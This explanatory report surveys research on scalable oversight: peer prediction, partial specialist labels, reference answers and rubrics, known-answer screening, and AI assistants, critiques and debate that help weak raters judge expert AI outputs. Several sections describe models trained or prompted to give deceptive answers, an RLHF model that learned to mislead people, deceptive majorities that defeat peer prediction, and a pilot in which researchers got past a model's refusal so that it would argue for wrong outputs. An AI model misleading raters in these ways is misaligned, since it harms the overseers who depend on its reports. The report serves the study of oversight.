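Several models answer the same question. A separate model, which may be much weaker, then estimates the probability of one model's answer with and without seeing another model's answer. The answer it sees scores higher if it raises that probability. The researchers repeat this for every pair of answers and average the scores. They call the scoring model the "expert", but it doesn't have to know the right answer.

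The models ranged from 135 million to 405 billion parameters, and the 37,079 questions covered 85 subjects. In the training experiment, the researchers taught a model with eight billion parameters to give deceptive answers, then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores over answers with low ones. A scoring model with only 135 million parameters was enough to recover most of the lost accuracy. Peer prediction with this small model worked better than asking a model with seven billion parameters to judge the answers directly.

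Peer prediction also separated honest answers from deceptive ones when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the scoring model. Direct judging did worse than chance when deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak scoring model relies heavily on what other participants wrote because it can't work out the answer itself. Helpful answers would then improve its predictions a lot, and misleading ones would do more damage. They saw similar trends with a model from Wen and colleagues that had learned through RLHF to mislead people without being instructed to.

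The method was much less reliable at identifying correct answers. The next table shows the correlation between each method's scores and whether an answer was correct, where 0 means no relationship.

| Parameters in the scoring model | Peer prediction | Direct judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
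| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the two largest scoring models, peer prediction tended to score wrong answers higher than correct ones. Qiu and colleagues point out that correlations with a yes-or-no outcome are often low, and when they averaged results by subject, the correlation with accuracy was 0.50. But the yes-or-no outcome doesn't explain why some correlations were negative. A developer would therefore need some questions with known answers to choose a suitable scoring model, and Qiu and colleagues recommend testing candidates on a small set.

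Results also varied by subject. The correlation between average scores and accuracy was about 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The method may work better on questions where different models can reason step by step to the same answer.

A deceptive majority could defeat the method. In one test with four participants and a seven-billion-parameter scoring model, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least two participants were deceptive. The method worked better with a much smaller scoring model, although results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. Shared error among lay raters poses a similar problem, but they can repeat the same false claim without being dishonest.

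The mathematical guarantee is only that no participant can expect to gain by being dishonest while everyone else is honest. It assumes that participants and scoring models start with the same beliefs about how answers are related. A second result allows different starting beliefs if the groups are large and representative of the same population. Neither result covers participants who coordinate their deception. The proofs also assume that each participant already has a personal answer, so they don't address raters who could either check an answer or just judge its tone.

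### When a specialist can only rule out an option

A developer may be able to get partial labels from specialists even when nobody can confirm the full answer. For example, a cardiologist might be sure that a patient's illness isn't a heart condition without knowing what the illness is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate an AI model's accuracy from such labels.

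Each question has K options, and each option has its own specialist. The researchers pick an option at random and ask its specialist whether it is the answer. A "yes" gives the full answer, and a "no" rules out one wrong option. Because the choice is random, the ruled-out option is equally likely to be any of the K − 1 wrong ones. The model's accuracy on these questions is then:

accuracy = 1 − (K − 1) × share of questions on which the model chose the ruled-out option

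Suppose specialists rule out one option on each of 300 four-option questions, and the model chose the ruled-out option on 30 of them, or 10%. A wrong answer has a one-in-three chance of being the ruled-out option, so the 30 detected errors suggest about 90 errors in total, and the estimated accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.1 = 70%. Yin and colleagues write this estimate as (K − 1)q − (K − 2), where K is the number of options and q is the share of questions on which the model avoided the ruled-out option. With K = 4 and q = 0.9, this gives 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%.

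The option that a specialist rules out has to be chosen at random. If specialists ruled out whichever option was most obviously wrong, the model would rarely have chosen it and would look too accurate. Specialists also have to be right, because if one rules out the correct answer and the model chose it, the formula counts this as an error and multiplies it by K − 1, just as it does a real error.

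Ruling out an option provides less information than giving the answer, so the method needs more labels:

labels needed = (1 + (K − 2) / accuracy) × number of full answers they replace

For a model that is right 70% of the time on four-option questions, about 386 of these labels give as precise an estimate as 100 full answers. With 16 options and 20% accuracy, the number rises to 7,100.

Yin and colleagues tested the formula on existing exams, using the answer keys to generate the specialists' labels. On questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, 300 labels per run gave an average estimate of 92.7%, which matched the model's accuracy on the full set. On GPQA, the average estimate was 59.2%, compared with 59.5% on the full set, but a typical run had a standard error of about nine points. On a small set of Japanese company reports with 16 possible industries, the estimate was 10.8%,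 while full answers gave 19.4%. These tests confirm the arithmetic, but they don't show how often real specialists would wrongly rule out the right option.

The labels can also help in developing AI systems. Yin and colleagues used them to guide software that searches for better ways to combine several AI calls, and the resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on three tests. For each search method, they reported results from the better of two ways of using the labels, which may make the results look slightly stronger.

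A lay rater couldn't simply take the cardiologist's place, because ruling out a heart condition also takes training. The method also needs a list of possible answers, which most open-ended questions don't have. It can estimate how often a model is right, but a developer can't use it to decide which of the model's remaining answers to trust.

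## How much does a reference answer help?

A reference answer helps most when raters couldn't have answered the question themselves but can easily tell whether an output matches the reference. The clearest measurements come from AI graders. In *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o graded answers to questions it had got wrong. Its agreement with human graders rose from a kappa of 0.21 without a reference to 0.67 with a human-written one. In the closest studies of human graders, everyone had a reference or a rubric, so the results show how consistently people use one but not how much it helps. References also contain errors, even after several experts have checked them.

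### Matching instead of judging

A rater with a reference answer can check whether an output matches it without knowing how to solve the problem. This is easiest when the answer is a number. Suppose a question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3), and the reference answer is 3. A rater who knows no geometry can accept an output of 3 and reject an output of 6.

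People are very consistent when they score AI answers to questions that each have a listed correct answer and a listed incorrect one. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), which used such questions, human raters agreed with one another on 95.7% of the answers. GPT-4o, which saw both listed answers, agreed with one rater on 90.2% and with another on 86.0%.

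Matching an answer against a reference can mislead a rater when the reasoning matters as well as the conclusion. Suppose the task is to prove that the sum of two odd numbers is always even. The reference writes the numbers as 2j + 1 and 2k + 1, where j and k are whole numbers, and adds them to get 2(j + k + 1), which is even. The AI's proof writes both numbers as 2k + 1 and adds them to get 2(2k + 1), which is also even. But using k twice makes the two numbers equal, so this proof covers 3 + 3 but not 3 + 5. The two proofs look almost the same, so a rater who compares them without following the algebra will probably accept the invalid one.

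Raters can also make the opposite mistake and reject a correct answer because it looks different from the reference. Suppose a calculus exercise asks for a function whose rate of change is 2 sin x cos x. The reference gives sin²x, and the AI gives −cos²x. Both are correct, because sin²x is always 1 more than −cos²x, and adding a constant doesn't affect the rate of change. A rater who doesn't know this sees a different function with a minus sign and rejects it. A project can avoid some of these false rejections by listing several acceptable answers.

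Many real answers are partly right, which makes matching harder still. *Climate Finance Bench* (2025) had a person grade 330 AI answers as correct, incomplete or incorrect, then gave AI graders the same answers along with reference answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the person's grades 84% of the time under a lenient rule that treated "incomplete" as "correct", but only 69% under a strict one. The AI graders could usually tell whether an answer was at least partly right, but were less reliable at detecting that it was incomplete.

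### How consistently people grade with a reference

Even with a reference, people often disagree when they have to check a whole answer. In a study by Krumdick and colleagues, analysts with degrees in financial subjects graded 1,200 AI answers to questions on business, mathematics and reasoning. They had a human-written reference for each question and could look things up, but not ask a chatbot. All three analysts gave the same verdict on only 54% of the answers. On another 13%, they reached no majority or the majority chose "not sure". One likely reason is that they had to mark an answer wrong if any part of it was wrong, so they couldn't stop at a matching conclusion and had to decide how serious each small flaw was.

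The results were similar in a Korean study, *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (Son, Ko and colleagues, 2024). Fifteen annotators scored AI answers from 1 to 5. All were native speakers with a university degree, and five were authors of the paper. They had half an hour of training, a scoring rubric and a reference answer that represented a 5, and they had to justify every score. Two annotators scored each answer:

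| Difference between the two scores | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| None | 52.2% |
| One point | 30.7% |
| Two points or more | 17.1% |

The annotators agreed much more often than the 20% expected if they had chosen scores at random. But the tasks included creative writing and proposing solutions to social problems, where an answer can be as good as the reference without resembling it. The annotators agreed most often about the worst answers and least often about the best, as we would expect if a reference is more useful for spotting failure than for ranking good answers. The study measured how often annotators agreed with each other, not with outside experts, and nobody scored the answers without a reference.

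### Rubrics for open-ended answers

A rubric lists what an answer should include and avoid, so answers with different wording can both score well. HealthBench, the collection of health questions whose physicians often split on borderline answers, works this way. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, explain the scoring. Each criterion is worth a positive or negative number of points, and the score is the total for all the criteria an answer meets, divided by the maximum possible positive total. An invented rubric for the Paxlovid and verapamil question might look like this:

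| Criterion | Points | Does answer B meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Warns that the two drugs can interact | +5 | Yes |
| Warns that blood pressure may fall too far | +3 | Yes |
| Advises asking a doctor or pharmacist before combining them | +2 | No |
| Recommends stopping verapamil without medical advice | −4 | No |

Answer B scores (5 + 3) / (5 + 3 + 2) = 80%. A lay rater could probably grade it without knowing any pharmacology, because the expertise went into writing the criteria. But if answer B also invented a "safe" dose, it would still score 80%, because no criterion covers doses. Hisada and colleagues note that earlier work had raised the concern that rubrics can miss errors nobody anticipated.

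Even experts who agree on what a good answer should contain can disagree about whether a particular answer contains it. Hisada and colleagues adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan, with 1,022 criteria. Two physicians reviewed each conversation's criteria and judged whether an AI answer met them. Both physicians approved 93.6% of the criteria without changes, but they gave the same verdict on the AI answers only 75.6% of the time (kappa 0.51). The study didn't test lay raters, who would face the same ambiguity.

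A criterion can also be right in one country and wrong in another, such as one that gives an emergency number. In a case about cough syrup, changing only the product name to the Japanese one would have penalised an accurate statement about the Japanese product's ingredients. Hisada and colleagues had an AI grader apply both a rubric adapted for Japan and a machine translation of the original. The verdicts differed on 17.7% of the criteria whose text had changed, compared with 7.3% when the grader repeated the same grading. The ranking of 18 AI models stayed much the same, so a flawed rubric may be good enough to compare models but still give many individual answers the wrong label.

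### What AI graders gain from a reference

Results from AI graders are only indirect evidence about people, but researchers can easily have the same grader judge the same answers with and without a reference. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues reported that AI judges were weak at judging mathematics, reasoning and coding answers, and that showing the judges a reference written by an AI model improved their agreement with people. *SciEx* (2024) found that reference answers generally brought AI graders' marks on scientific exams closer to experts'.

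Krumdick and colleagues showed that the benefit of a reference answer depends on whether the grader can answer the question itself. The table gives GPT-4o's agreement (kappa) with the human verdicts when it graded one answer at a time.

| Reference | Questions GPT-4o had answered correctly | Questions it had answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o's own answer | 0.52 | 0.24 |
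| Written by a person | 0.59 | 0.67 |

A human-written reference helped modestly on questions that GPT-4o could answer and much more on those it couldn't. Using GPT-4o's own answer as the reference hardly helped on questions it had got wrong. Good references could also make up for a weaker grader. Qwen 2.5, with only seven billion parameters, reached an overall kappa of 0.63 with human-written references, compared with 0.52 for GPT-4o using its own. But this advantage disappeared when the models had to pick the correct answer from a pair.

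A lay rater who can't answer a technical question is in much the same position as a model that can't, so a good reference should help the rater a lot too. The size of the benefit may differ, though, because GPT-4o probably knows that sin²x and −cos²x differ by a constant, while most lay raters don't. The analysts who supplied the human verdicts had also used the same references as the AI graders, so both could follow a mistake in a reference, and the study would count this as agreement.

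Grading with a reference involves more than comparing words. Krumdick and colleagues tried simple software that picked whichever of two answers was more similar to the reference. Methods based on shared words reached a kappa of at most 0.26, and methods that compare meaning numerically reached 0.38. AI graders given the same references scored from 0.50 to 0.87.

A grader also can't use a reference to catch a false claim about something the reference doesn't mention. Son and colleagues planted false information in well-rated answers, for example by changing the start of Japan's colonial rule over Korea from 1910 to 1110. They kept 54 altered answers in which all three human reviewers recognised the error. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded these answers using the study's standard instructions, which included a rubric and a reference. Each model pointed out the error in only nine of the 54.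 When the models saw the unaltered answer beside the altered one instead, they found 26 and 32 of the errors.

The original answer was almost identical to the altered one, so any change stood out. An ordinary reference covers the same topic in different words and may not mention the altered fact. Newer models would probably catch more of these errors. People also missed some of them. Son and colleagues discarded another 34 altered answers because the reviewers could not identify the errors, even though they only had to judge whether the altered passages were true.

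### Using a few known answers

A developer who can't get a reference answer for every output can still prepare them for some outputs and mix those in with the rest. The developer can use these outputs to train raters, as in the fish and painting games, where players improved with practice but scored lower when the right option was missing. For AI answers, the feedback should probably explain each mistake as well as point it out.

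Questions with known answers can also screen out poor raters, but a handful isn't enough to reliably distinguish, say, raters who catch 80% of wrong answers from those who catch only 50%.

| Test | Chance that the better rater passes | Chance that the worse rater passes |
|---|---|---|
| Catch at least 4 of 5 wrong answers | 74% | 19% |
| Catch at least 14 of 20 wrong answers | 91% | 6% |

The test also needs some correct answers, because otherwise a rater could pass by rejecting everything. The wrong answers should be real mistakes by a current model, because a rater who can spot an absurd answer may still miss a persuasive one.

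Raters who pass can then receive different weights. In the earlier example of a pharmacist and four lay raters, Dawid and Skene's method treated the pharmacist as the least reliable because it had only the raters' own labels to go by. Known answers would reveal the mistake. Suppose they show that everyone accepts 95% of correct answers, but that the pharmacist accepts 5% of wrong ones and each lay rater accepts 80%. If the lay raters all accept a new answer and the pharmacist rejects it, then, starting from even odds:

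odds that the answer is correct = (0.95 / 0.80)⁴ × (0.05 / 0.95) ≈ 0.10

This is a probability of about 9%, so the pharmacist's judgment outweighs those of all four lay raters. A lay rater's acceptance is weak evidence because lay raters accept nearly everything. If they tend to accept the same wrong answers, their combined votes should count even less.

A developer who only wants to know how often a model is right can correct the total instead of the individual labels:

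share correct = (share accepted − false acceptance rate) / (acceptance rate for correct answers − false acceptance rate)

Suppose raters accept 81% of a model's answers. If they accept 95% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones on questions with known answers, the model is right (0.81 − 0.60) / (0.95 − 0.60) = 60% of the time. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses the same two rates in its estimates for AI judges, and its method can allow for judges that do better on some kinds of output than on others.

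The correction is accurate only if raters make mistakes about as often on the questions with known answers as on the rest. Experts can most easily supply references for questions with clear answers, and raters probably make fewer mistakes on those. If raters actually accept 70% of wrong answers in the main batch, the model is right only 44% of the time, not 60%.

Developers check AI graders in a similar way. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used GPT-4.1 to grade 3,474 of the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results. It first tested the grader on 3,000 responses that physicians had already graded. The grader scored 0.707 on a measure that averages its performance on "met" and "not met" verdicts, where 1 would mean perfect agreement with the physicians. HealthBench's developers reported a similar result.

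### When the reference is wrong

The triangle question above comes from MT-Bench, a test for chatbots, and its original reference was wrong. GPT-4 wrote it and made an arithmetic error, so it gave the area as 0 and concluded that the three points lie on a straight line. A rater who trusted the reference would reject the correct answer of 3. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 references for mathematics and reasoning questions in MT-Bench were wrong or inconsistent.

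They also measured how much harm a wrong reference does, using questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly.

| Reference shown to AI graders | Kappa with human verdicts |
|---|---|
| Written by a person | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o and confirmed correct by people | 0.61 |
| Taken from a different question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Edited to be wrong | 0.21 |

A wrong reference was much worse than none, mainly because the graders rejected correct answers that contradicted it. In a few cases, an AI grader noticed the error and overruled the reference. Lay raters could rarely do this, but they could be given a "the reference may be wrong" button that sends the answer to an expert.

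The small gap between the top two rows was not statistically significant. Experts may therefore be able to check AI-written references instead of writing their own. This could save a lot of time, since each of the study's new finance questions took about an hour to create. But a model that graded with its own answer as the reference became more lenient towards its own mistakes.

Expert-written references can also contain errors. FrontierMath is a set of very hard math problems written and vetted by expert mathematicians. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a 12 June update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems and left 338. According to systems-analysis.ru, Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12. The changes affected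 problem wording and how Epoch marks solutions, so the 42% isn't simply the share of wrong reference answers.

For software, automated tests often take the place of a reference answer. Three experts reviewed each of the 500 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified before its release in 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently over 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found flawed tests in at least 59.4% of the 138. Some tests are so specific that they reject correct solutions. For example, a test might require a function name that the task never mentions.

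OpenAI audited tasks that o3 had struggled with, so the share of tasks with flawed tests is probably much lower than 59.4% in the whole set. But even if the other 362 tasks had no flaws, the share would be about 16%.

Wrong references distort the results more as models improve. Suppose 5 of 100 references are wrong, and no AI answer happens to repeat one of those mistakes. If a model is right half the time, about 52 of its answers will differ from the references, and only two or three of those will be correct. If a model is right 98% of the time, about seven will differ, and five of those will be correct. Most of the stronger model's answers that are rejected under strict grading by the references will therefore be correct.

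Existing labels can also be too sparse to serve as references. Benchmarks for search engines usually label only some documents and count the rest as irrelevant. For *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) asked 46 contractors with degrees in the relevant subjects to grade 2,268 documents without seeing the existing labels. In pairs of one document that the contractors found useful and one that they did not, the useful one had the higher benchmark label only 65% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for random labels. The researchers mostly chose cases where the benchmark labels and their own method disagreed, so the labels may do better on a typical sample.

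### New results and machine-checked proofs

No reference answer exists when an AI system is the first to solve a problem. Epoch AI now tests models on unsolved problems from a public list named after the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each model gets one attempt per problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours. By 29 October 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the problems. For solutions from its own tests, Epoch links to a proof in Lean where one is available.

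Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs so that a computer can check every step. In the example about odd numbers, Lean would reject a proof about any two odd numbers if it used k for both. A rater who can't follow the argument can run the checker and learn whether the steps are valid. The result doesn't depend on how persuasive the proof sounds or how many other raters accepted it.

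The rater still has to know what statement the proof establishes. Someone must translate the original problem into Lean, and the translation can be wrong. Suppose a problem asks for a proof that every number of a certain kind has some property, but the translated definition accidentally excludes every number. The statement is then trivially true because no number could contradict it, and Lean will accept a proof of a few lines. Authors can also add their own assumptions in Lean or mark a step as unfinished. A rater can use the software to list these, but judging whether the definitions and assumptions match the original problem usually takes a mathematician.

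Checking the statement is often much less work than checking the whole proof, because the statement may be a few lines long and the proof hundreds of pages. An expert in the field still has to judge whether the result is new or important.

Most technical answers can't be checked this way. Whether Paxlovid interacts with verapamil depends on what happens in patients' bodies, which a proof can't establish. A computer could check the arithmetic in a dose calculation, but a pharmacist would still have to decide whether it was the right calculation for the patient.

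## How does peer information compare with help from an AI system?

In an early experiment by Bowman and colleagues, chatting with an AI model raised non-experts' accuracy more than pooling their unaided answers did. Raters tend to benefit when the system gives them something to check, such as a quotation or a specific objection, but when it gives them a verdict along with its reasoning, they often follow the verdict even when it is wrong. The comparison with peers is mostly indirect, because the main experiments on AI help didn't show raters one another's labels.

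### What the rater receives

AI safety researchers have proposed several ways for AI systems to support a rater. The rater can question an AI assistant, read a model-written critique, or judge a debate between two models. The table applies each method to the claim in answer A of the drug example that Paxlovid and verapamil don't interact.

| Help | What the rater might see | What the rater still has to do |
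|---|---|---|
| Vote count | Seven of nine raters chose answer A | Guess how those raters decided |
| AI assistant | Replies to the rater's own questions, such as how the body breaks down verapamil | Think of useful questions and notice false replies |
| Critique | An objection that Paxlovid slows the breakdown of verapamil | Check that claim |
| Debate | The same objection, a defence of answer A, and each model's reply to the other | Decide which claims hold up |

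A peer's comment can serve the same purpose as a critique, but few lay raters would know enough pharmacology to write this one. The software-written feature comparisons in the bumblebee experiment combined peer information with AI help.

### Questioning an AI assistant

Bowman and colleagues tested both pooled answers and AI help with the same small groups. Four people answered exam questions on specialised subjects, and another four answered questions about long stories under a five-minute limit. Every question had four options. The AI model had 52 billion parameters and often made mistakes. In the table, votes from more confident people count for more.

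| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Four people's vote | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| AI model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |

Pooling unaided answers raised scores on the exam questions by about nine points, half as much as access to the model did. It made almost no difference on the stories, probably because nobody had time to read them properly. Pooling also helped people who had used the model, so a developer can use both.

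These numbers come from only eight people, and the questions answered with and without the model were different random samples of 100. The unaided participants couldn't search the web, so some of the model's advantage may have come from being able to look things up. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which a rater of new AI outputs wouldn't. This doesn't seem to have taught them much, since their accuracy with the model rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the work.

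The model also made people too confident. On the exam questions, average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, more than accuracy did. The four people's combined answer reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 questions, but it was right on only 81% of those. Participants sometimes accepted plausible false claims because they didn't know enough to doubt them.

They did find ways to catch some mistakes. One was to ask about each option as a separate true-or-false question, each in a new conversation, and look for inconsistencies. Another was to ask for facts and definitions before asking for an answer. A lay rater could do the same with the drug question by asking what each drug does before asking whether the two interact.

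### Debates about stories the judge has not read

A rater who questions one assistant has to notice its mistakes unaided, while in a debate an opponent has a reason to point them out. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* with 19 people, most of them from New York University's debate team. Two debaters read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it, one right and one wrong. The judge hadn't read the story and saw only the debaters' arguments and short quotations from it, which the software marked as genuine. In other sessions, the judge heard from a single "consultant", who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

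In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment with human judges but used GPT-4 Turbo as the debaters and consultants. For each argument, the model wrote 16 drafts and software picked the most persuasive one.

| Who argued | No help | One consultant | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | Not tested | 74% | 84% |
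| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | Not tested | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Debate between GPT-4 debaters in 2023 made no significant difference to judges' accuracy, partly because GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer, compared with 60% when a human consultant did. When the GPT-4 consultant argued for the right answer, judges were right 74% of the time.

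Using language models as judges, Khan and colleagues also found that the judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. If this also holds for people, a rater who relies on a single AI adviser may be at greater risk of error as models improve, unless something else challenges the adviser's claims.

Judges in debates still made avoidable mistakes. In 25% of the human debates that ended with a wrong verdict, the judge had stopped after one round, before either debater could reply to the other. In 38%, the judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater. Michael and colleagues also scored judges on their confidence:

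score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × number of extra rounds

A judge who says 50% at the start and stops scores −1. The average score was −0.89 in human debates but between −1.16 and −1.24 in the other three settings. Judges in those settings were right at least 74% of the time, yet on average they would have scored better by saying 50% and stopping. Some of the gap comes from the penalty for extra rounds, and much of the rest comes from confident mistakes. A judge who gives the right answer only a 5% chance loses 4.3 points. Confident mistakes could be similarly harmful when raters pass their confidence on to peers.

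Khan and colleagues used peer labels to choose their judges. They trained 30 people and kept 21, based on how much they agreed with one another and how well they explained their decisions. This method didn't rely on known answers, but it would favour the wrong people if most of the group shared a mistake. Khan and colleagues don't report how the rejected judges would have done.

The judges in both studies could have understood the story but weren't allowed to read it. They could usually tell what a genuine quotation in plain English meant, but a lay rater may not understand a genuine quotation from a pharmacology paper. Khan and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and add that without verified quotations a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer is right. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage shrank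 in earlier experiments when judges could read the passage. Part of the benefit therefore came from finding evidence for the judge, so the 88% is better evidence about raters who lack documents than about raters who lack training.

### Judges who could not read code

Researchers at New York University tried to test the harder case, in which the judge can see everything but doesn't understand it. They recruited five people with no programming experience, all of whom had worked on the experiments by Khan and colleagues. Each question showed a short program, an input and two possible outputs, and the judge had to decide which output the program would produce. Either two models argued for different outputs or one model argued for an output chosen at random. Judges could also search the web.

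The researchers ran two pilots, each with ten debates and ten consultancies, and then dropped the project. In the first pilot, GPT-4 Turbo couldn't argue competently for wrong outputs on easy questions. The second used harder questions and Claude 3 Opus, which refused to help when its instructions suggested misleading anyone. The researchers removed those instructions and gave the model a doctored record of the program's steps. The model arguing for the wrong output still made obvious mistakes, and on the harder questions so did the one arguing for the correct output.

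Judges did well with a single consultant, so the dishonest models weren't fooling them and a debate had little to correct. The researchers therefore didn't count the pilots as evidence against debate. The pilots don't support it either, and leave open whether debate can help lay people judge expert work. Newer models may argue better, which would make the experiment easier to run.

The judges also rarely used the search engine, visiting less than one website per session on average. Giving lay raters a way to check claims doesn't ensure they will use it.

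### Checking an objection or taking its word

In the 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues, the judge saw both the task and the proposed answer, but all the judges were language models. A stronger model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem. A second copy of that model, the critic, chose whether to agree with the solution and explained why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the model that proposed the solution defended it, and there was no critic.

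They measured accuracy with macro-F1, the average of two scores:

F1 for a label = 2 × correct uses / (2 × correct uses + wrong uses + missed uses)

Macro-F1 averages two F1 scores, one for "correct" and one for "wrong", so a judge can't score well by approving everything. In the earlier example of two raters who are both 90% accurate, the one who marks all 100 outputs "correct" has a macro-F1 of 0.47, and the one who reads them has 0.78.

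| Stronger model → judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic (points) | Judge did its own checking, without → with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B → Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro → Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 → Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B → gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B → Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

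The last column covers a review of cases where the judge's verdict was right. In the three pairings where the critic helped, judges nearly always worked through the problem themselves. In the other two, judges checked less after a critique and often just summarised its objection. Elasky and colleagues describe this as treating a critique as testimony instead of a claim to verify.

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, describes a judge assessing a program with and without a critic's help. The program had to build a tree, a branching diagram of n points, whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, or 5 for three points, but the program only ruled out totals below n, so it would accept a total of 3. Without the critic, the judge retraced the sample cases and approved the program. When the critic pointed out the true minimum,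 the judge worked through the three-point case and rejected the program.

In the other example, the critic correctly objected that a program failed when n was zero. The judge dismissed this with high confidence, claiming the program had a special rule for zero. It had no such rule, and reading the code would have shown this.

The critic was also better than the judge at spotting wrong answers in the three successful pairings, but not in the other two. Five pairings are too few to tell whether the critic's skill or the judge's checking mattered more. The first gain also depended partly on the judge's instructions, since it fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

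A strong AI critic will usually know more pharmacology than a lay rater, so the more likely obstacle is the rater's ability to check the critic's objections. The rater can search for a cited paper that the critic says doesn't exist, but may have to take the critic's word that an answer misjudges how strongly Paxlovid blocks an enzyme. A rater who relies on a vote count always has to take the voters' word.

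Where the critic helped, it lowered judges' acceptance of wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points and hardly changed how often they rejected correct ones. This is a better result than in the film-review experiment by Lu and colleagues, where a peer's label made people doubt both wrong and correct AI labels. But the judges and tasks differed so much that the comparison is only suggestive.

The critic's first message produced nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. This may not hold when developers use debate to train a model. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that an extra rebuttal helped more when the judge was weaker, nearly offsetting the accuracy lost by using a weaker judge.

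Critiques can help human judges too. In earlier work cited by Elasky and colleagues, model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes invented problems (Saunders and colleagues, 2022; McAleese and colleagues, 2024). A rater who believes an invented problem may still reach the right verdict, for example by correctly rejecting answer A because a critique falsely claims that verapamil is an antibiotic. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) point out that most experiments record only whether the judge's verdict was right, not whether the judge found the real error. They provide solutions from medicine, law and other fields, with the actual mistakes marked by experts, so that researchers can test both.

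### An AI verdict as a social signal

People seem to treat a bare AI verdict much like another person's, judging by the film-review experiment and *Do as AI say*.

Jain and colleagues tested how raters respond to different parts of an AI fact-checker's output. They focused on 280 sentences where the fact-checker was unsure and its verdicts were right only 60.5% of the time. The table shows raters' accuracy separately for sentences the AI judged correctly and sentences it judged incorrectly, even for raters who didn't see the verdict.

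| What raters saw | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly below unaided raters |

Only the quotations helped raters when the AI was right without harming their accuracy when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped more when the AI was right but misled raters when it was wrong, so overall accuracy didn't significantly improve. A verdict alone did no statistically significant harm, but a verdict with a confidence score did. Raters who saw two AI arguments for opposite verdicts, much like a one-round debate, did no better than without help. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the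 AI.

The best form of help also changed as the raters gained experience. In a later round, unaided raters judged 82.7% of the full set of sentences correctly, up from 75.1%. The quotations no longer improved their accuracy on the difficult sentences, and the AI's full output with confidence scores lowered it. A developer who tests an assistant once and keeps using it could therefore make the ratings less accurate.

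People are especially likely to miss an AI system's mistakes when spotting them requires understanding. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. The researchers prepared the figures themselves but told participants they came from an AI. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required applying the rules for what counts as a valid figure, even though those rules were on the screen.

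Some participants had to supply the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong. They flagged fewer errors than people who only had to click "incorrect", but they also rejected fewer correct figures, so the effect on overall accuracy was small. Asking raters to justify only their rejections of AI answers may similarly push them towards approval. Asking them to justify approvals as well would remove that imbalance.

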